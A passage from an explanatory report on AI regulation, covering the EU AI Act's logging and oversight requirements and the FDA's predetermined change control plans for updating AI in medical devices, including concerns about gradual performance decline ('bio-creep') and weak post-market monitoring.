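Other articles of the Act support some of the safeguards. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and their technical documentation must, where relevant, describe where the training data came from and how the developer labeled them. Organizations that use such a system generally have to keep its logs for at least six months, as Osborne Clarke's text shows. That may be too short for a lender tracing an error in loans that take years to repay. The Act also requires that people who oversee a system be able to remain aware of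 automation bias, but this awareness does not make their labels independent.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles updates to AI in medical devices through *predetermined change control plans*. A manufacturer describes future changes to a device's AI when it first applies for permission to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

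The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August. An earlier final version existed by February, when Baumhardt (2025) noted in *Small Change* that the FDA had widened the guidance's scope from machine learning to AI in general. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. These are recommendations, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

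A plan of this kind could require every safeguard in the email provider's example, but its value depends on the details. A manufacturer whose plan compares each update only with the previous one could follow it exactly and still allow bio-creep. Feng and colleagues wrote their study because the FDA's first proposal, in 2019, did not specify how such a gate should work. Hatherley and Sparrow report that the early proposals were also criticized for giving little indication of how anyone would monitor the devices, and for even suggesting that manufacturers might do it themselves.

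Public evidence on how devices perform after several updates under such a plan is hard to find. To detect a gradual decline, a regulator would need results from every version, including the one it first approved, on the same independently labeled cases.
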